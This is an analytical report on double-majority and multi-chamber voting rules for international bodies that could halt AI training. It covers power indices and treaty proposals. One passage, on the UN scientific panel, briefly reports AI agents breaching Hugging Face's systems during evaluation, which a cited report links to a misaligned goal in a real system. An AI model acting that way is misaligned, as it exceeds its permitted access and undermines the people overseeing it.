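# Double-majority and multi-chamber voting in international AI decision bodies

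## What is a double majority, and what would an AI body use it to decide?

A double majority rule passes a proposal only if it reaches a required share in each of two separate counts. Federations and international organisations use such rules when their members differ greatly in size. In the Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote on laws, most laws need support from enough member states, and those states must represent enough of the EU's population. An international body governing AI could count both states and their computing capacity, or compute, because training the most advanced AI models takes enormous amounts of it and few states have much.

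Suppose that seven states, A to G, belong to a body that can order a company to stop training a model. A holds 45% of the compute that the body counts, B 25%, C 10%, D 8%, E 6%, F 4% and G 2%. The body votes on whether to halt a training run by a company in A. A and B vote no. The other five states vote yes, but together they hold only 30% of the compute. If the decision needs a majority of states, the run stops. If it needs a majority of compute, the run continues. The run also continues under a double majority, which requires more than half of the states and more than half of the compute.

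The rule can also block the large states. Suppose A and B want to raise the limit on how much compute a single training run may use, and the other five object. A and B have 70% of the compute but only two of the seven votes, so their motion fails.

### The basic terms

Suppose a body has four members, W, X, Y and Z, whose compute shares (each member's part of the total compute that the body counts) are 60%, 20%, 15% and 5%. Each member votes yes or no once, and the body counts the votes in two ways, called tallies. The share of votes that a proposal needs to pass a tally is its quota. The quota is three of the four states in the state tally and more than half of the compute in the compute tally.

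| Members voting yes | States | Compute | States alone | Compute alone | Double majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 60% | fails | passes | fails |
| W and X | 2 | 80% | fails | passes | fails |
| X, Y and Z | 3 | 40% | passes | fails | fails |
| W, Y and Z | 3 | 80% | passes | passes | passes |

A winning coalition is a set of members whose yes votes are enough to pass a proposal. Under the double majority, W and any two other members form one. A blocking coalition is a set whose no votes are enough to stop a proposal. Y and Z can block a proposal together even though they hold only a fifth of the compute, because the two remaining states are too few to pass the state tally.

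W is a veto player because it can block any proposal alone, and so belongs to every winning coalition. A dictator can also pass any proposal alone. If the body counted only compute, W would be a dictator, because its 60% share meets the quota. With the state tally added, W cannot pass proposals alone but can still block them.

Counting only compute would be a single weighted vote, in which members hold unequal numbers of votes and one tally is measured against one quota. The International Monetary Fund works this way, and it shows that a country can have a veto that the treaty doesn't state. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a self-described rough research note drawn partly from conversations with language models, reports that IMF amendments need 85% of the votes and that the United States alone holds enough to block them.

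The last term is the default, meaning what happens if the body reaches no decision. In the seven-state case, the default settles the result. Suppose C to G want the run stopped, A and B want it to go ahead, and nobody changes their mind. If training may proceed unless the body votes to halt it, the five states fail to halt it and the run continues. If every large run needs the body's approval in advance, A and B fail to get that approval and the run never starts.

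### One vote counted twice, or two groups voting

In both bodies above, each state votes once and the organisation counts the votes in two ways. Some existing institutions do this for their most serious decisions. According to Forethought, amending the rules of the International Development Association, the World Bank arm that lends to the poorest countries, requires the approval of three fifths of the members, together holding four fifths of the voting power. The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, another part of the Bank, requires two thirds of members and 55% of shares.

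A chamber is a separate group of voters whose majority a proposal needs to pass. A panel of scientists sitting alongside a council of states would be a chamber. The International Seabed Authority, which governs mining on the deep ocean floor, sorts the states on its Council into chambers by their interests. A substantive decision there can win two thirds of the whole Council and still fail in one chamber.

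The distinction changes the calculated chance that a proposal passes. Suppose W, X, Y and Z are each as likely to vote yes as no, independently of the others. Of the 16 possible patterns of votes, 5 meet the state quota of three yes votes, and the 8 in which W votes yes meet the compute quota. Four patterns meet both quotas, so the proposal has a 25% chance of passing. Multiplying 5/16 by 8/16 gives about 16%, which is too low because the two tallies aren't independent. W votes yes in four of the five patterns that meet the state quota, so a proposal that meets the state quota is very likely to meet the compute quota too.

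Now suppose each state sends one delegate to a chamber that counts states and another to a chamber that counts compute, and every delegate decides independently. The quotas are the same as before, but multiplying the two chambers' chances of passing is now correct, and the chance of passing both drops to 16%. If each government instead gave both of its delegates the same instructions, the figure would return to 25%, because the two chambers would be counting the same votes in two ways.

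Adding a chamber of outsiders also means that unanimity among the states no longer guarantees passage. When all four states vote yes, a proposal is certain to pass both tallies, but a chamber of experts can still reject it. If that chamber has five members and decides by majority, no single expert can block a proposal, but the chamber can. Such a group is a collective veto player because a proposal needs the support of a majority of its members, but not of any particular member.

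### The decisions at stake

A body with real powers over AI would have to take at least five kinds of decision:

- finding that a capability threshold has been crossed, for instance that a model can carry out serious cyberattacks unaided;
- ordering a halt to a training run, or to all runs above some size;
- lifting a halt;
- changing a compute limit;
- admitting new members.

Proposals for an expert chamber tend to start with whether a model has crossed a threshold, because that is a question of fact, at least on paper. Ordering a halt is a political choice with large costs for whoever hosts the computers. If the founding treaty makes a halt follow automatically from a finding that a model has crossed the threshold, states voting on the finding would know that they were also voting on the halt, and some would let that influence how they judge the evidence.

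For both of these decisions, training probably continues by default, so every extra hurdle favours the developers. This is a serious drawback if the evidence arrives late. The UN's scientific panel on AI warned in its preliminary report of July 2026 that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Once a halt is in force, it continues by default. The two majorities that made it hard to order now make it hard to lift, and a group of states without enough votes to impose a halt may have enough to keep one in place. A treaty could set different quotas for ordering and lifting a halt, but its drafters would need to judge whether it is worse to halt training needlessly or to let dangerous training continue.

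A compute limit is intermediate between these cases. If the members cannot agree on a new limit, the old one stays in force, even as better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same compute.

Admitting new members changes the voting body. If three states with no compute join A to G, the majority needed in the state tally rises from four out of seven to six out of ten, so A and B need four allies instead of two. The compute tally does not change. States with a lot of compute therefore have a reason to care who joins and to want admission to require passing both tallies.

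### Why states have wanted two counts

Equality between states is the older principle. The Covenant of the League of Nations gave every member one vote in the League's Assembly, as Knowledge Ecology International's *Voting rights in treaties* (2024) notes. UN Secretary-General António Guterres applied the same idea to AI in July 2026 when he said, "Every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). But AI capacity is distributed very unequally. According to International Telecommunication Union figures cited in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), the United States, China and the EU account for over half of the world's most powerful data centres, American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work,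 and more than 150 countries have no such data centres. Since the UN has 193 members, even a two-thirds majority there could consist entirely of states without one. If a body counted only compute, and credited each data centre to its operator's country rather than the country where it stands, two governments could decide for everyone.

Each side has some reason to refuse the other's preferred count. According to Forethought's summary of the scholarship, weighted votes make it easier to get powerful states to join but expose weaker ones to exploitation, while majority voting by equal states is quick but hard to sell to those who expect to lose. The dispute is already visible in AI diplomacy. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly, where each state has one vote, overwhelmingly approved the 40 members of the scientific panel over strong American objections, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves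 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). A commentary in India's World argues that Beijing's AI diplomacy counts on developing countries forming the majority wherever states negotiate the rules. Requiring both counts protects each camp from being outvoted on the other's terms, but it also lets either camp block a decision that the other thinks urgent.

### What exists at the end of 2026

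No international body can currently take a binding vote to halt AI training. The UN has two AI institutions, which the General Assembly created together in August 2025, and neither makes rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 independent experts who write assessments. Its first thematic brief, in September 2026, dealt with AI agents that breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating them. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reported that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. This is close to the kind of finding that a threshold vote would produce, but it has no legal consequence.

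The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gathers governments, companies and researchers for two days a year. Camelli and de Mooij call it a "non-negotiating format" and say the next session is in May 2027. A draft of the founding resolution (UN, 2025) limited both institutions to non-military matters, so neither would cover a training run in a defence programme. More broadly, Natorski (2025) finds in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that states remain the decisive actors in AI diplomacy and that their agreements are soft law, meaning commitments without legal force.

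The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed and will host in Shanghai, comes closer to being a body that votes. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and more followed. According to Magliveras (2026), a Council of all members makes decisions, and two thirds of the members must be present. The Council first seeks consensus, and if every effort fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting.

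The agreement's route from consensus to a vote resembles that of the World Trade Organization. The South Centre's *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026) explains that consensus there means that no member present formally objects. If WAICO reads the word the same way, any member present can block a decision until the Council gives up on consensus. In a body of 29, as few as 14 votes could then carry a decision, because the quorum is 20 and a two-thirds majority of 20 is 14. Magliveras calculates 13, which is just short of two thirds. Seven of those 20 members could block a decision.

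This is a single tally of states, so China has the same one vote as Lesotho. Equal votes may not mean equal influence, and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing from a European standards office in China, leaves open whether members will in practice adopt Chinese-led standards. The briefing lists 37 members as of August, none of them the United States or an EU country, and describes most members' technological capabilities as limited. If WAICO added a second tally weighted by compute, China alone would therefore very probably hold more than half of it, which would give China a veto.

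WAICO also lacks the powers that would make its voting rule matter for a halt. Magliveras lists its functions as matching supply with demand, building capacity, coordinating rules and standards, and cooperating with other organisations, all for civilian AI. He thinks it might still produce legally binding principles one day. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported on 10 November that China was the first of 38 founding members to approve it.

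Binding rules on AI come from national governments and the EU. Camelli and de Mooij contrasted the EU, which has binding testing requirements for some AI systems, with the United States, which as of January 2026 relied on executive orders, voluntary company disclosures and non-binding guidance. A national regulator's order applies to companies in its jurisdiction, and other states do not vote on it. The EU is a partial exception because its member states jointly passed the AI Act of 2024 through the Council, which uses a double majority. But the Act is a general law enforced by the European Commission and national authorities, and member states do not vote on individual models.

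## Which voting rules have been proposed for AI bodies?

Voting rules for a body that could halt AI training exist only in drafts by researchers and campaigners. Most of these drafts cover what the body should limit and how it would catch cheating in much more detail than how its members would vote. Only one of the drafts that set a voting rule requires two majorities.

### Votes by equity, plus a majority of founders

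Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a double-majority rule for a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The project would be called "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite organisation that governments set up in the 1960s. Its nine founders would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with each other, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip industry. Members would agree to stop training frontier models outside the project.

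One proposal would allocate votes by equity. The US would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries that have refrained from large unauthorised training runs and from attacks on members, with half divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23% would be sold in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, although only countries could vote.

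Most decisions need more than half of the votes, so the US can pass or block them alone, which makes it a "dictator" in voting theory. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). States that join later don't count toward the founders' two thirds. Major decisions include the goals that developers train the AI to follow, when to deploy a model, and whether to publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

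The table shows five example votes on a major decision. It assumes that the eight smaller founders hold equal stakes, about 1.9% each, and that countries own all the other equity. The last column applies the treaty text in Forethought's appendix, which differs from the main proposal.

| Members voting yes | Votes | Founders | Main proposal | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone except the US | 48% | 8 | fails | fails |
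| All nine founders, nobody else | 67% | 9 | passes | passes |
| Eight founders including the US, nobody else | 65.1% | 8 | fails | fails |
| Everyone except four smaller founders | 92.5% | 5 | fails | passes |
| The US and all later members | 85% | 1 | fails | passes |

The US can block a major decision alone because the other members together hold only 48% of the votes. If the US is in favour, any four of the other founders can still block the decision because only five founders would remain in support. Even the four smallest, which together hold at most 7.5% of the votes, could do this.

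The founders together have 67% of the votes, a third of a percentage point more than they need to pass a major decision. They can therefore pass one even if every later member objects. Later members have at most 33%, so they can block a decision only if founders with more than a third of a percentage point join them. Forethought wants to encourage China to join, though not as a founder. Even if China bought all of the 23% on offer, it would be well short of a veto.

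The draft treaty drops the separate count of founders' votes and requires only two thirds of all votes. The US keeps its veto, but the other eight founders lose theirs. Even if all eight vote no, their 15% of the votes cannot stop a decision that the US and the later members support. Forethought describes the main proposal's rule as a meaningful constraint on American power, but the treaty text removes most of it. The change matters more because the treaty's list of major decisions is longer and includes amendments to the treaty itself.

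Sales of equity to companies could remove the rest. Company shares carry no votes, so if the quota is two thirds of the votes that countries actually hold, each share a company buys raises the American percentage. Once companies owned 22 of the 23 points on sale, countries would have 78 points, and the American 52 would be exactly two thirds of them. Under the draft treaty, the US could then pass major decisions alone, as it could at the start, before anyone had bought any of the 23 points. Under the main proposal, it would still need the support of five other founders.

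If the quota is instead two thirds of all equity, including shares without votes, the effect is reversed. Company-held shares account for 23 points, so only 77 can be cast in favor, and members with slightly more than 10 points can block a decision. A treaty would have to specify which quota applies.

Neither of Forethought's lists of major decisions mentions approving training runs. Under the draft treaty, members need the organisation's approval to train a model with more than 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used in training, and the organisation can change that limit. If approvals are ordinary decisions, the US could approve or refuse any such run alone. Enforcing the agreement is a major decision, so the US could also veto action against itself.

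Forethought adds two physical checks on the US. Leaders of all the founding states would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres. If each leader could use them alone, any one founder could halt the project's computers without a vote. The founders would also each hold part of the encrypted model weights, if technically feasible, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Because this rule counts founders rather than equity, any four could keep a model locked, whatever the result of a vote by equity.

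If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. Permanent arrangements would have to replace the interim treaty within five years of that date, or in 2045 if that is sooner. Forethought calls the note work in progress and the plan "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". It chose the 52% figure for political feasibility, because it thinks the likely alternative to the project is American domination of AI without any partners.

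### Vetoes for the United States and China

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want to prevent the building of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Some existing models already exceed that limit, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, which they estimate used about four times as much. The treaty itself imposes the halt, so no vote is needed to start it. The voting rules matter for changing the halt, making exceptions and policing smaller runs.

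Article III creates a Coalition Technical Body, which does the daily work under a Director-General, and an Executive Council above it, whose first members are the United States and China. The Council decides by consensus, so a proposed change fails if the two disagree. Each can also veto any decision of the technical body. Other states have no vote, though the Council may invite some of them to join its debates.

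When inaction would be a security risk, the Director-General can change the compute thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of prohibited research without waiting for the Council. An emergency change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, so one member can end it by withholding consent. According to the commentary on the article, any Council member can veto the technical body's rapid decisions, which suggests that a veto could end the change before the thirty days are up.

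Under these vetoes, each government can block the other's training runs more easily before they start than after. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, so the American inspector can refuse a Chinese company's run. If both approve and monitoring later finds worrying abilities in the model, the technical body can order a pause, but China can veto the order.

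Challenge inspections, which check suspected violations, have a similar weakness. The Council must approve them by consensus, so Article III lets a suspected Council member block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues partly compensate by having the US and China each use their own intelligence agencies to verify compliance independently.

The Council can add members, and under the consensus rule each new member would have a veto. Scher and colleagues prefer to limit how many parties must consent to a change, so that the agreement can adapt quickly. They leave the final membership to negotiation because, they argue, other powerful states will join only if the terms suit them.

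*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shares much of its wording with MIRI's draft but has almost the opposite voting rule. Its Executive Council has fifteen members, each with one vote and none with a veto. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have reserved seats, and the other ten members are elected with regional balance. Most decisions need a majority, but appointing or recalling the Director-General and allowing exceptions to the training limits need two thirds.

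Ten votes are exactly two thirds of fifteen, so the ten elected members could outvote the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France together on every question. Those five could not stop the Council by staying away either, because its quorum is also ten. Six members could defeat anything that needs two thirds by voting no, and could prevent the Council from taking any decision by staying away. Defeating an ordinary decision by voting no takes eight members when everyone is present.

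The If Anyone Builds It draft also has a Conference where every party has one vote. The Conference revises the treaty's technical annexes on the Council's recommendation, so both bodies must support any change. The two bodies are not independent, because the Conference elects ten of the Council's members and the Council's members also vote in the Conference.

For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the website's draft counts no response within thirty days as approval, unless the agency gives notice that it needs longer. MIRI's agreement instead requires both inspectors to sign before a run can begin.

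A state with a large AI industry would find MIRI's version much easier to accept, since nobody could tighten or loosen the limits without its consent. But if the United States and China both wanted to lift the halt, other countries could not prevent it under the Council's rule.

### Signatures on a chip

In the drafts above, a government that loses a vote could still refuse to comply. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider AI chips that would enforce the outcome of a vote. Each chip would contain a processor that blocks computations that break a set of rules, such as training above a certain size without safety tests. The chip would accept new rules only if they carried the right cryptographic signatures. To escape the rules, a state would have to defeat the chips' protections or start producing chips without them.

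In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, every approver on a fixed list must sign each update. The approvers would probably be major states or groups of states, and each could veto any change. Aarne and Petrie argue that this prevents a faction from using the rules for its own political ends. However, the most risk-tolerant approver sets the standard for everyone, because no restriction passes until that approver is worried too. A longer list of approvers makes this problem worse and slows every update.

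Small states might have little reason to join such a system. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a bloc of them share one approver's signature. The bloc would be a collective veto player if it made its decisions by majority.

Aarne and Petrie propose k-of-n voting, where an update needs k of n votes to pass. Some states could have more votes than others, and a few large companies might bargain for votes as well. Forethought's rule for decrypting model weights has this form, with k = 6 and n = 9. Aarne and Petrie put the number of votes needed to block at n−k, but the correct number is n−k+1. Under Forethought's rule, if three of the nine founders refuse, the other six can still approve decryption, so blocking it takes four.

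They expect major states to insist on having their own blocking shares. Without one, a state could face a rule that slows down a type of chip or model used mainly in that country, or other members could threaten such a rule until a leading country shares its technology. Nobody knows how to write rules that are guaranteed to be neutral, so a state could not rely on the wording for protection. A system that began with k-of-n voting would then tend to end up working like one with named approvers. The American veto over IMF amendments fits this prediction.

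Aarne and Petrie also give the case against blocking shares. Some states may want a supermajority to be able to restrain one member, particularly if AI threatens to concentrate power in that member's hands. A state that doesn't know whether it will be the one restrained might accept the risk. This argument seems unlikely to persuade the US or China at present, because each has a fairly good idea of whether it would be the one restrained.

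The chips would have to receive updates because each set of rules would expire after a period such as three months, which would prevent anyone from using an old version. If the approvers failed to agree on a replacement, every chip would lock down instead of continuing under the current rules. One approver could therefore refuse to sign and threaten to shut down the world's AI data centres unless the others gave it what it wanted.

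Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some fraction of the approvers extend the current rules, which raises the problem of how large that fraction should be. If one signature is enough, a government could sign stricter rules in public while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. If a majority of three approvers is required, any two can refuse to extend the rules and make demands of the third.

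In the worst case, a state that has secretly defeated the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign any further change to the rules and so remain the only state free of those controls. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make the scheme unacceptable to major powers.

They also consider letting chips fall back on a restrictive baseline that would permit small computations and perhaps ordinary use of existing models. States could then tolerate losing a k-of-n vote more easily. But they doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely, and consider the baseline very hard to build into early versions of the chips.

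### Proposals that leave the rule open

Other proposals specify who votes or how to weight the votes, but don't give enough detail to work out who could block a decision. The campaigner Rufo Guerreschi wants states to write an AI treaty in an assembly modelled on the American Constitutional Convention of 1787. *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI*, from 2024, initially weights votes in that assembly "by population and GDP", because states differ so much in power and three billion people are illiterate or lack internet access. It gives neither a formula for the weights nor a quota.

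Whether the assembly combines population and GDP into one weight or requires a majority of each could decide the result. Suppose one group of states has 60% of the population and 30% of GDP, and the remaining states have 40% and 70%. If the assembly averages the two percentages, the richer group has 55% of the vote and can pass a proposal alone by simple majority. If it requires separate majorities of population and GDP, neither group can pass a proposal without help from the other. Guerreschi's texts describe a weighting, which suggests a single tally.

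The 1787 model might add a second count at a later stage. *Harnessing AI*, a page from the same initiative, recounts that the convention adopted the constitution by simple majority, but that the constitution then needed ratification by at least nine of the thirteen states. If an AI assembly copied both steps, a weighted vote would settle the text and a count of states would then decide whether it took effect. A later appeal, *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, aims to give China, the US and other powerful states more say in the process, in the name of "geopolitical realism".

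*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that leaves the decision to experts at AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test models. The institutes would set the compute threshold above which models need testing. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member states would have to ensure that its developer paused work. The treaty does not specify what happens if the institutes disagree.

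The wording can be read in two ways. Scholefield and colleagues write that institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which could mean that one doubtful institute is enough to stop development. They also write that the pause follows when the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable. If that determination had to be unanimous, one unworried institute could block the pause. They list seven jurisdictions with such institutes, so under majority voting four could prevent a finding of unacceptable risk.

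Access to evidence may matter as much as votes. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in its own jurisdiction, so the institutes would need to accept each other's results. For an American model, the other institutes might then depend on the American institute's report, which could give it great influence over the finding even with one vote among many.

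*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European research institution modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. A board of member countries would sit alongside two independent expert boards, one checking that the work serves the institution's mission and the other dealing with scaling and deployment. The expert boards would provide guidance, but they are not chambers in the strict sense, since member countries would keep ultimate control and a proposal could go ahead without the expert boards' majority.

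*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a joint project for countries other than the US and China. Members would oversee an appointed leadership that can act quickly, and the paper warns against the lengthy consensus processes that have slowed some earlier projects. It doesn't name a voting rule. Its thirty or so authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, so this omission isn't limited to marginal proposals.

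### No votes by compute

None of these proposals counts votes by compute, and no other proposal published in 2026 appears to. Forethought's equity scheme comes closest to doing so, because it gives more votes to members who contribute more. Instead, compute usually determines what the body regulates, through limits on training runs or clusters of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews several other international schemes, including an AI agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate and a global "pause button" for compute, and places them all at the conceptual or early negotiation stage.

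A drafter who wants both superpowers to join might avoid weighting votes by compute, because the US has far more of it than China. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of global AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. The US could then meet a two-thirds compute quota alone, while China could block a decision only if the quota were above 85%. Requiring a majority of states would not give China a veto either, since it would have one vote among many. If Aarne and Petrie are right that major states will demand a blocking share, China would have reason to prefer the veto that MIRI's proposal gives it by name to a double majority of states and compute.

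The table lists who can block a decision under each rule. Where one state can block alone, the table also lists the smallest blocking coalition without that state, if the rule allows one.

| Proposal | Rule | Veto players | Smallest blocking coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, ordinary decisions | More than half of votes by equity | US (also a dictator) | US; none without it |
| Forethought, major decisions | Two thirds of votes by equity, and six of nine founders | US | US; without it, any four founders |
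| Forethought, major decisions in the draft treaty | Two thirds of votes by equity | US | US; without it, members with more than a third of the votes |
| Scher and colleagues, Council decisions | Consensus of the Council | US and China | Either one |
| Scher and colleagues, technical body's decisions | Stand unless a Council member vetoes them | US and China | Either one |
| If Anyone Builds It, Executive Council | Majority of 15 members, or two thirds for some decisions; quorum of ten | None | Any six members |
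| Aarne and Petrie, named approvers | Every approver signs | Every approver | Any one approver |
| Aarne and Petrie, k-of-n voting | k of n votes | Any state with at least n−k+1 votes | Members with n−k+1 votes between them |
| Guerreschi's assembly | Votes by population and GDP, no quota given | Unknown | Unknown |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Safety institutes judge the risk, no rule given for disagreements | Unknown | Unknown |

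## Who can block when a majority of states and a majority of compute are both required?

No published proposal weights votes by compute, so the easiest way to see who could block under such a rule is to count the votes in hypothetical bodies. Two examples, each with seven states, cover the main cases. In Example 1 a single state holds more than half of the compute, and in Example 2 the largest state holds 30%.

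### Defeating one tally is enough

Under a double majority, a coalition can block a proposal exactly when it can block at least one of the two tallies, states or compute. *The golden number and Fibonacci sequences in the design of voting* (Freixas and Kurz, 2014) defines a blocking coalition as one whose non-members do not form a winning coalition. If a coalition votes no and everyone else votes yes, the proposal fails when the yes voters miss the state quota, the compute quota or both.

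Adding a second tally can create new blocking coalitions but never removes an old one. A member with a veto in either tally can veto the whole decision. No member can be a dictator if the state tally needs more than one state, because a dictator would have to pass both tallies alone.

If a proposal needs the votes of k of n states, any n−k+1 states can block it, so when four of seven must agree, any four can block. Whether a coalition can block on compute depends on the members' shares and the treaty's exact wording. A coalition with a share s of the compute can block if the remaining 1−s is too little to meet the quota q.

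| Treaty wording | Blocks with a share of | If q is 50% | If q is 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least q | more than 1−q | more than 50% | more than 15% |
| More than q | 1−q or more | 50% or more | 15% or more |

A veto player is a blocking coalition with one member, so the same table shows who has a veto. The "more than" and "at least" wordings give different results only when a coalition's share falls exactly on the threshold. If China held exactly the 15% of compute that Abecassis and colleagues estimate, it would have a veto under "more than 85%" but not under "at least 85%".

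### Example 1: one state with most of the compute

State A holds 55% of the compute, B 20%, C 10%, D and E 5% each, F 3% and G 2%. A proposal needs more than half of the compute and at least four of the seven states.

If the body counted only compute, A would be a dictator, because the other six hold 45% together and their votes could never change a result. A vote can also be worthless when no member holds a majority. Freixas and Kurz note that Luxembourg had no influence in the European Economic Community's Council between 1958 and 1973. It had one of the 17 votes, and a proposal needed 12. The other five members had four or two votes each, so their votes for a proposal always added up to an even number and could never total 11, the only number at which Luxembourg's vote would have mattered.

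When a majority of states is also required, A needs the support of any three other states to pass a proposal. A keeps its veto because the others still can't reach half of the compute without it. Any four of the other six states can also block. The body would need A's consent to halt a training run there, even if the other six all agreed. If A wanted to loosen the compute limit, it would have to persuade three other governments.

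### Measuring the power to act and to block

A list of blocking coalitions doesn't show how hard it is for the body to act at all. The sociologist James Coleman proposed measures for this in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968) and applied them to the US Congress and the UN Security Council.

 

Seven states can vote yes or no in 128 patterns, and Coleman's approach treats every pattern as equally likely. *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting* (Leech, 2002) gives the formulas. Let n be the number of members and w the number of patterns in which the proposal passes. For each member, let h be the number of swings, which are winning coalitions that would lose if that member left.

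- The power to act is w/2ⁿ, the share of all patterns in which the proposal passes.
- A member's power to prevent action is h/w, the share of winning coalitions that would fail without it.
- A member's power to initiate action is h/(2ⁿ−w), the share of losing coalitions that would win if it joined.

A seven-member body that must be unanimous has a power to act of 1/128. If any one member could order a halt, as anyone can set off a fire alarm in Leech's example, the power to act would be 127/128.

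Lionel Penrose devised an older measure in 1946, and John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure is h/2ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that a member's vote decides the result when everyone else votes at random. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) shows that it is the harmonic mean of Coleman's two individual measures. All three are equal when exactly half of the patterns pass, as under a simple majority of an odd number of states.

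In Example 1, a proposal passes if A and at least three of the other six states vote yes. Those six can vote in 64 ways. Fewer than three vote yes in 22 of them (one way with none, six with one and 15 with two), so a proposal that A supports passes in the other 42. The power to act, meaning the share of all 128 voting patterns in which a proposal passes, is therefore 42/128, or 0.33. If only one of the two majorities were required, a proposal would pass in 64 patterns, giving 0.5.

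A's power to prevent action is 42/42, or 1, because no proposal passes without it. B's departure defeats a winning coalition only if the coalition has exactly four members, which must be A, B and two of the other five states. Ten of the 42 winning coalitions are of this kind, so B's power to prevent action is 10/42, or 0.24. C to G each have the same power as B, since their compute never affects the result.

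| Rule in Example 1 | Power to act | Power to prevent: A | Power to prevent: each other state | Penrose–Banzhaf: A | Penrose–Banzhaf: each other state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| States only | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.33 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.16 |

Even with its veto, A has a power to initiate action of only 42/86, or 0.49, compared with 1 if only compute counted.

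The Penrose–Banzhaf measure can also be used to find how often each state gets the result it voted for, which Felsenthal and Machover give as one half plus half of the measure. Under the double majority, A gets its way in 83% of voting patterns and each other state in 58%. If only compute counted, A would always get its way, and the others would do so half of the time, by chance. If only states counted, every state would get its way in 66% of patterns. The small states should therefore prefer a double majority to a vote by compute, and one vote per state to either.

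### Why the small states score lower when more coalitions can block

The double majority has more blocking coalitions than a plain majority of states, but it lowers each small state's power to prevent action from 20/64 (0.31) to 10/42 (0.24).

Under a plain majority of states, the 64 coalitions with four or more members can block. The double majority adds 22 more: A alone, A with one other state, and A with two others. Each of these includes A, which can block alone, so no small state gains a new way to block.

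The small states also lose some of their chances to be decisive. Under a plain majority of states, there are 64 winning coalitions, and B could make 20 of them lose by leaving. Ten of these are among the 42 coalitions that include A, and the other 10 are among the 22 that don't. B is decisive in a larger share of the coalitions without A because they need four of the remaining six states and have fewer votes to spare. The double majority turns all 22 into losing coalitions, which leaves B decisive in 10 out of 42.

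The lower score reflects that small states can no longer pass a proposal over A's objection. Any four of them can still block one, as they could before. The index measures how often one state's departure would defeat a proposal that is about to pass, so a government that wants to know whether it and three allies could stop a decision can find the answer in the list of blocking coalitions.

### Raising the compute quota to 85%

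If a proposal in Example 1 needs at least 85% of the compute, and still four states, B becomes a veto player alongside A, because the other states hold only 80% of the compute without B. C does not become a veto player, because it holds only 10% and the others can reach 85% without it.

A proposal can pass only if A and B both vote yes, and the other five states can vote in 32 ways. In 22 of these, the states voting yes hold at least 85% of the compute. One of the 22 fails because only A, B and C vote yes, and although they hold exactly 85% of the compute, they are only three of the seven states. The other 21 pass, out of 128 possible voting patterns, which gives a power to act of 0.16.

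The state tally now changes the outcome in only one of the 128 voting patterns. If the treaty said "more than 85%", 18 patterns would pass and the state tally would never change the outcome, because every coalition with that much compute has at least four members. A high enough quota in one tally can therefore turn a double majority into a single weighted vote in practice.

| Member | Compute | Power to prevent, quota over 50% | Power to prevent, quota 85% | Power to initiate, quota over 50% | Power to initiate, quota 85% |
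|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 1 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
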